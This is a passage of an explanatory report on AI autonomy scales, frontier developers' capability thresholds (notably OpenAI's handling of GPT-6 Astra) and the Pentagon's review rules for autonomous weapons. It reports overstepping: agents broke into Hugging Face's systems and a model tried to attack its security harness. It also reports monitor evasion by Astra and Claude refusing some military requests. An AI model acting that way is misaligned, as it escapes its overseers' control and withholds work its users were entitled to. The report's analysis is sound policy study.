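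When the nurse is an observer (L5), the program sorts every patient and the nurse watches a log. On Feng and colleagues' definition, the nurse can't correct individual entries and can only switch the whole program off. Nurses must then assess all new arrivals, so the hospital has to keep enough trained staff within reach and keep them in practice even though they rarely do triage. One missed patient a day will hardly show in the log, so to notice the problem, somebody has to follow up patients who waited and count how many became worse.

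The program's percentile is the same in all three arrangements, although Morris and colleagues' table lists only the roles up to collaborator as likely for an Expert narrow system.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out the top level. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argue that people face more risk as they hand more control to an agent. All four worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Their scale ranks systems by how much control the model has over how a program runs. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes new code and runs it.

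The last step matters most to their argument. At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for instance, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own functions may create a security breach that nobody foresaw, or get around a safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues assessed how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy and truthfulness. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy. Some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow too, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They reviewed research, products and news coverage, but didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

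Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control when people have a second source of information, as they did here, but the triage nurse reading the program's own summary doesn't have one.

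The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that human control doesn't always make a system safer, and that limits on what an agent can affect may do more for safety. Feng and colleagues point out that users can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a human in the loop "often impractical" and warns of automation bias. It also describes sandboxing, which restricts the ways an agent can affect the outside world. One of Feng and colleagues' examples of an L5 agent is Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing code. A ban on building agents like Voyager would protect nobody. But an L4 agent that needs only one careless click before it acts could be about as dangerous as an L5 agent with the same powers.

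Mitchell and colleagues could answer that a contained program isn't fully autonomous in their sense, because they write of code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". But their table omits this condition and puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top. Because of this ambiguity, people who agree on the proposed ban may disagree about whether anyone has broken it. For example, *Defining AI Agents*, from September 2026, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

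The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sandboxing can't always work for systems that have to act directly in the world, and the triage program is one of them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. They appeared unable to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them. On Mirsky's scale, an agent needs that ability to move from L2 to L3, because an L3 agent hands control to a person before a task exceeds its abilities. The case against full autonomy is therefore strong for agents that can do irreversible harm and can't tell when to stop, but weak for agents that can't affect anything outside a simulation.

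Critics of full autonomy also disagree about how long their objection should hold. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) opposes fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development", so better evidence of reliability could change its conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control permanently, even over AGI.

### Who uses these scales

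Recent revisions mostly separate autonomy from other properties. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades research systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, and requires separate reports of capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. Zheng and colleagues also separate capability from permission. They expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three of their five permission levels, where people still carry out, instruct or supervise the work. The Levels of AGI have changed less, though Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4, which was originally "Virtuoso".

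The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. A profile from the University of California, Berkeley, has six levels and, like that scale, makes the user an observer at the highest level, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*.

Governments have made the most use of autonomy levels for cars. The US Department of Transportation used SAE's levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. For AI agents, autonomy levels have so far appeared mainly in guidance and discussion papers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, identifies five levels in a paper that does not set policy, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*. Singapore published a framework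 for agents in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as guidance with four parts, one of which is to make humans "meaningfully accountable".

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that regulators are wrong to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but the paper claims there is a break in how systems are built. This objection is stronger against vague wording like the Act's, which names no levels, than against a scale that marks a break, as SAE's does at level 3 and Mitchell and colleagues' does where agents begin to write their own code.

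Sources also disagree about whether responsibility should depend on an agent's level of autonomy. Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, based on the British rules for cars. Users would bear most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, and developers would bear more of it as users lost control. The British regulators are stricter with organisations that use agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, their paper warns that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, whatever the agent's autonomy. The two positions are compatible if the first is about who compensates a victim and the second is about who must obey the law. The hospital with the triage program could recover money from the developer after a patient was harmed, and still have to answer to its regulator for giving the nurse no control except an off switch.

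## AI developers' own capability thresholds

The OECD's levels and the Levels of AGI don't require anyone to act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, have set themselves thresholds that do, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further. The company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed it.

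### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, and a model at the Critical threshold creates a new route to such harm. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
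|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human involvement |
| Cyber attack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
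| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer for each of them would | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months |

At the High threshold, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, for weapons and cyber attack, have safeguards against misuse in place before release. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version of the framework did not yet specify them, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out.

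OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has one threshold for models that could help develop new biological and chemical weapons and another for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to both thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to Schuett and colleagues, all three companies' frameworks in 2025 included some commitment to pause if a model crossed a threshold and the company could not make the model safe.

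### From test to release: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, is the clearest test of these rules so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before reaching a firm judgement, which is sensible when a model could do damage during testing.

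OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

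On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. No test score could have settled this, because the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The experts' published examples covered only one browser and one operating system, so someone had to judge whether Astra could do the same on other systems. OpenAI took the cautious view, but a company under more commercial pressure could have read the definition more narrowly.

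The safeguards had to address both attackers using the model and the model going beyond its instructions. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse attackers more often. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent and refusal were the only defence, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses programs that detect misuse and limits who can use the most advanced cyber features. A small group of testers received access first, with a wider group of defenders to follow.

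The second danger had already occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI then built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also runs under monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the flagged action before the task continues, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. This form of human approval depends on a user who may want the task to finish.

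OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra respects security limits better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra, the first model to need Critical safeguards, therefore makes one of them, monitoring, less effective.

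It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. *Path to Astra* states what Critical safeguards must achieve, such as robustly preventing attackers from using the model, but doesn't specify what result would count as passing, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met a standard or OpenAI simply judged them good enough. Still, the threshold changed the company's behaviour, and monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

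### Pausing without a pledge

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from one critic, Nathan Calvin, that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

The policy still has effects. In November Anthropic activated part of it shortly before its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI held back Astra's successor,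 GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Companies can evidently slow down without promising to do so. A promise matters most when a delay is expensive and competitors carry on, but Anthropic is no longer bound by one in that situation. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

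OpenAI proposes shared thresholds to address the problem of competitors. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main measure, which is a model's uncertainty about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number means better prediction. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra.

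Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a rule. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

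### What the thresholds leave out

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or irreparable. Harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. If a benefits agency used a model that wrongly refused 50,000 claims, the case would fail at least two of the criteria, because the agency could have done the same with ordinary software in 2021 and could still pay the claimants.

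The weapons thresholds apply to a model that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but a model that chooses missile targets falls outside all three areas. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a cyber attack without human direction, only as a subject for research. The framework therefore has no separate threshold for any of the OECD's three concerns.

Developers cover medical advice, legal decisions and benefits in their usage policies, the rules customers accept with the product, rather than in their capability thresholds. These policies typically require a qualified person to review the model's output. Usage terms largely govern military use too, and Anthropic has been in dispute with the US military over them. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also handles political persuasion outside its thresholds, by limiting campaigning and lobbying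 and investigating misuse.

A usage policy depends on what the customer does with a model, so the duty to involve a doctor applies however well the model performs. That duty is hard to enforce, however. Anthropic revised its policy in autumn 2026, and Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes a new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Anthropic enforces that ban mainly by letting the model end the conversation. It can't enforce a rule on professional review in the same way, because the review happens after the conversation, where the developer doesn't see it.

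### Companies as their own judges

Experts want outside oversight of these decisions. The survey by Schuett and colleagues, a team from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked in autumn 2024 for views on 98 statements, again scored from −2 to 2. Respondents most strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also wanted thresholds that governments can enforce (1.46) and that come with a justification (1.42). Support for numerical thresholds was much weaker (0.62).

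Concern about conflicts of interest ranked second among all 98 statements, with a score of 1.54. Letting companies alone set thresholds had the least support (−1.43), but respondents didn't want governments to set them alone either (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, researchers and the people affected (1.08), with accredited outside bodies checking whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.28). Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of a requirement to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

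The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and it may have given the impression that they were. Its results are therefore better evidence of what experts want from a threshold than of whether they support having one.

By these standards the frameworks do poorly on enforcement and somewhat better on outside checks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California law and the EU's code of practice. But its Preparedness Framework includes practices that current law doesn't require, and OpenAI's leaders can relax those without breaking the law. In August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, though OpenAI would make the final judgement. According to thezvi, the AI testing organisation METR questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the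 risk was low.

A company can end up judging its own progress, as Anthropic did in its work on biological weapons. Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds ways around its safeguards as well as hundreds of outside participants in its reward scheme could. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic built the system and made the comparison itself.

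Respondents also wanted thresholds to be updated as AI changes (1.47). This makes revisions like Anthropic's in August hard to judge, because a revision can either correct a badly worded threshold or keep a company from crossing one. An outside panel would have less reason to revise a threshold for a company's benefit, since it would have no product to release.

### The objection from safety engineering

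Engineers who certify reactors or aircraft, by contrast, first need to know how much risk society will accept from a particular use, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025). They then have to show, in a structured argument called a safety case, that a specific system in a specific setting stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, held that the technical expert's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk.

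Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of this discipline without its rigor. For example, Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set a target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already set. Developers also promise that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the term. Khlaaf and West warn that military officials may see familiar terms and approve systems that would fail the established standards.

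Those standards are far more demanding. One common scale has four safety integrity levels. A protective system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level may fail no more than once in 10,000. Astra let through 8.5% of the attempts to trick it, which would put its refusals, taken alone, at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, since Astra has other layers of protection and its testers were trying to make it fail.

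The developers' best answer starts from that last point. Failure rates come from experience with a defined system in a defined setting, but a general-purpose model has no single setting. Unlike a worn valve, an attacker also keeps looking for the one request that works. OpenAI argues that new dangers may call for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. A capability threshold can trigger those safeguards before anyone has the data to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI has since moved closer to the older methods, with safety cases and a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release.

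In 2026, OpenAI's Astra produced working attacks on well-protected software, and other OpenAI agents broke into a real company. Khlaaf and West had earlier dismissed many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. The events favour the developers on this point, and it would have been reckless to wait for an agreed failure rate before adding safeguards.

The objection remains strong when a customer uses a model for a particular task. A hospital needs to know how often a model misses an urgent patient, and an army needs to know how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter. A model can be below all of OpenAI's thresholds and still be unfit for either task. Khlaaf and West cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operational use.

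## United States review of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has had a rule for weapons that choose their targets since 2012. The rule applies regardless of how well the weapons perform. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued it that November as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes this in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, mostly to turn a vague review process into one that officials could follow, and that it imposed no major new limits.

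### What sets off a review

The Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. The definition includes weapons under human supervision, because they will attack unless the operator steps in.

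A semi-autonomous weapon is one that the military intends to use only against targets an operator has selected. The weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose the moment to fire and steer the missile. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank doesn't count as a group, because an order to destroy any tank of that model in a valley would leave the weapon to select the targets.

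Senior officials must review a weapon if it is autonomous and no exemption applies. In the four-part form of a threshold, the domain is weapon systems, the consequence is the review, and the measure is a yes-or-no question about what the weapon does, with no performance score involved. A gun that fires at anyone who moves inside a fenced zone therefore needs a review, but a far more capable weapon does not if an operator selects its targets. The rule also covers autonomous weapons without AI, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cites a defence official as saying that not all autonomous weapon systems will contain it.

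This kind of trigger is easy to apply. Officials can tell from a design document whether a system needs review, before test results exist, and a contractor can't avoid the review by claiming its software is too simple to matter.

The directive's weak point is the word "intended". Suppose a drone's software can select targets, but the military intends to use the drone only against targets an operator selects. The drone appears to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, yet the directive's flow chart exempts weapons "only intended" for semi-autonomous use. Commanders must then get approval before using it in any other way. If an enemy jammed the radio link, the drone would be useless unless it selected targets itself, and commanders would face pressure to ignore that restriction.

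The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore seems not to cover software that only draws up target lists for people to use. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a definition broad enough to treat the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as itself a weapon system.

### One drone in three roles

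A small armed drone whose software recognises vehicles and aircraft could be used in three roles. In the first, an operator watches the drone's video and picks out one truck, which the drone follows and hits. In the second, the drone circles over a base where soldiers live and shoots down attacking drones by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. In the third, it searches ten square kilometres for armoured vehicles and attacks the ones it finds.

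| Role | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a chosen truck | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No | Exempt if the drone has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised defence of a base | Drone | Autonomous | No | Exempt as supervised defence against equipment |
| Search and attack | Drone | Autonomous | Yes, twice | No exemption applies |

Using the drone to search and attack would still require a review even if an operator watched it and could stop it, because human supervision exempts a weapon only when it is defending something.

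The exemption for bases applies only if the targets are equipment rather than people, the attack is urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defences, and the base has people in it. A drone that also fired at people climbing the fence would need a review. The same exemption covers ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board. A second exemption covers the supervised defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations, and a third covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a beam that disables an engine.

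These exemptions are mostly sensible, since people may have only seconds to react to an attacking missile and a mistaken shot will often destroy only a machine. But equipment can have people inside it, and a defence system that never went through the senior review could kill an aircraft's crew by mistaking the aircraft for an attacking drone.

If the army bought one model of drone with all three modes, the whole system would need a review. So would a drone already in service if a software update gave it the search-and-attack mode. Improving the recognition software from 80% accuracy to 99% would not by itself change any row of the table. A substantial change to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon does require a new review, even if the new version scores no better than the old one.

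Exempt drones still need testing, a legal review and approval through the department's ordinary procedures for buying weapons.

### What the reviewers must see

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, and for this the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of policy, technical and legal staff supports the officials.

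At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans. The search-and-attack drone must be able to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. Its design must account for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The developers need a plan for realistic tests, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

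Before the drone is fielded, officials need evidence that testers have assessed its reliability in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need training and controls they can readily understand. Someone must watch for changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must finish their review.

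A weapon's function thus triggers the review, and its reliability then has to be proved. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but gives no number for an acceptable level. It does make work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" a research priority for the department. US aviation, by comparison, has a numerical limit. Without a number, reviewers can demand more reliability from a weapon used near a town than from one used in the open sea, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

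The directive's best-known requirement is that the people who command and operate a semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require human approval of each attack. A commander using the search-and-attack drone could perhaps satisfy the requirement by choosing the area, the hours and the type of vehicle to attack before launch.

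Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter practice than the directive requires. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, one told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The directive, though, lets the three officials approve a weapon that does both.

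In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if any one of the officials who conduct it asks. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and doesn't require the department to announce them. Legislative text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

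It is hard to know how strict the reviewers have been. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems. It cites a 2019 report to Congress that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review, and says that an official declined to discuss individual weapons when campaigners asked about this in January 2023. The department may have built nothing that needed review or may have kept its reviews secret.

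The evidence is better on the monitoring that should follow a review. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The unit that helps teach the department's principles for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey can't show how the directive's own reviews work, because the ten projects included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons, but it gives reviewers who rely on a promise of monitoring reason to ask who will do it.

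### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, or one tied to progress in AI. As of early December no reissued text seems to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

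Policy may have changed even though there is no public text. In April the department revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's reporters saw a new chapter, according to their report carried by NDTV. It describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

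The short deadline worried some in Congress. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported on a letter from Senator Gallego of Arizona to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the danger that enemies might manipulate autonomous weapons into harming civilians or friendly troops. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that another senator, Mark Kelly, had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans. If the provision became law, the department could no longer change that requirement by rewriting its own policy.

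Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions to make them clearer, as people now use them well outside the Pentagon.

Meanwhile the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The headquarters should begin operating by October 2027.

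### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The directive leaves officials to judge whether an autonomous weapon is reliable enough. In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to leave that judgement to them. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

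Neither side compromised. In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current frontier models too unreliable to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column. The company drew its line at the same function as the directive but justified it by what models can do now, so a more reliable model could remove the objection. Press accounts don't give a level of reliability at which Anthropic would agree. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy gives the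 argument some support, though they tested agents on ordinary computer tasks, not weapons.

The government's argument was about who decides whether Claude does lawful work. Its officials argued, as PJ Media summarises it, that Claude might refuse such work when a commander depended on it. They didn't accuse Anthropic of secretly sabotaging Claude. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

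This argument is serious because, if every supplier could add its own limits, a commander would need to know all of them before a mission, and voters can remove a government but not a software company. It addresses reliability less well. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department's own lawyers review whether each one is legal, so "all lawful purposes" could include a fully autonomous weapon once the senior officials had approved it. A supplier with evidence that its model was unfit would then have no say.

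The case over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk went to two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The first law defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under this law was unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that there was no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

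The second law is broader and covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security functions. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind.

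After the September ruling, the department could keep removing Claude from its systems and could forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling didn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, and Judge Lin's decision remained in effect. Anthropic was considering a further appeal. As reported, the two decisions were about the meaning of "supply-chain risk" and the government's motives, and they didn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets.

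NSPM-11 had strengthened the government's position in June, before either ruling. It prevents a vendor from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* adds that the memorandum requires tests of security and reliability. Overruling the developer is reasonable if the government tests the model and its testers are as good as the developer at finding the model's faults. The testers would be more likely to match the developer if developers had to share what they knew about those faults before each review.

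### Could a high enough accuracy settle the question?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons claim that good ones would spare civilians. A machine doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and it can wait for a clearer view where a soldier might shoot first to stay alive. If human operators hit the wrong target in 3% of attacks and drones in 1%, the drones would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 attacks instead of 30. Anyone who rejects the drones has to explain why keeping the decision with humans justifies 20 more mistakes.

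The comparison assumes that the number of attacks stays the same, which is doubtful. In the targeting doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", and the planned drone command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective" forces. If cheap drones made 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, a 1% error rate would produce 50 mistakes, more than the operators' 30. The extra attacks might shorten the war or replace bombs that kill more people at a time. But supporters would need evidence of this beyond the drone's accuracy.

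The share of a weapon's targets who are civilians also depends on where it operates. A drone might correctly recognise 99% of fighters and mistake 1% of civilians for fighters. Near a front line with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would mark 891 fighters and 1 civilian for attack. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would mark 99 fighters and 99 civilians, so half of its targets would be civilians. This is a good reason for the directive to require a new review when the intended surroundings change substantially.

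Drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake at once, because a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Human operators differ, so a disguise that fools one may not fool another. An average error rate therefore understates the danger of the manipulation Gallego asked about.

Better tests could deal with much of this, but many opponents would still object that no level of accuracy makes it acceptable to let a machine decide whom to kill. One reason they give is dignity, since nobody should die for matching a pattern when no human has considered their case. Another is accountability. An operator who picks the wrong truck can be asked why, but if a drone picks it, the commander may only be able to say that the weapon had passed its tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, such ethical concerns have led a growing number of states and organisations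 to call for regulation or a ban. Governments have discussed these concerns at talks in Geneva.

The usual defence of autonomous weapons is convincing for an empty stretch of sea but much weaker in a town, where the commander who launches a drone can't know in advance whom it will find. The defence is that war is already impersonal, since an artillery crew rarely sees the people it kills, and that the commander can still answer for choosing the weapon, the place and the time.

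An accuracy figure can cover only part of the decision to attack, because the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Testers can check whether a drone tells a tank from a bus, since that question has a right answer, but they have no such answer for whether to destroy a tank standing beside a full bus.

The argument from accuracy is strong for shooting down missiles, because there is usually a right answer, people are too slow to find it, and a missile has nobody on board. High accuracy is necessary for attacks on people, but it doesn't look sufficient. If autonomous drones were proved to kill far fewer civilians than human-selected attacks in the same war, it would be hard to insist on human selection for the sake of dignity alone. But there doesn't seem to be any public evidence of that, and the Pentagon's directive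 doesn't yet set even a minimum reliability figure.

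## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

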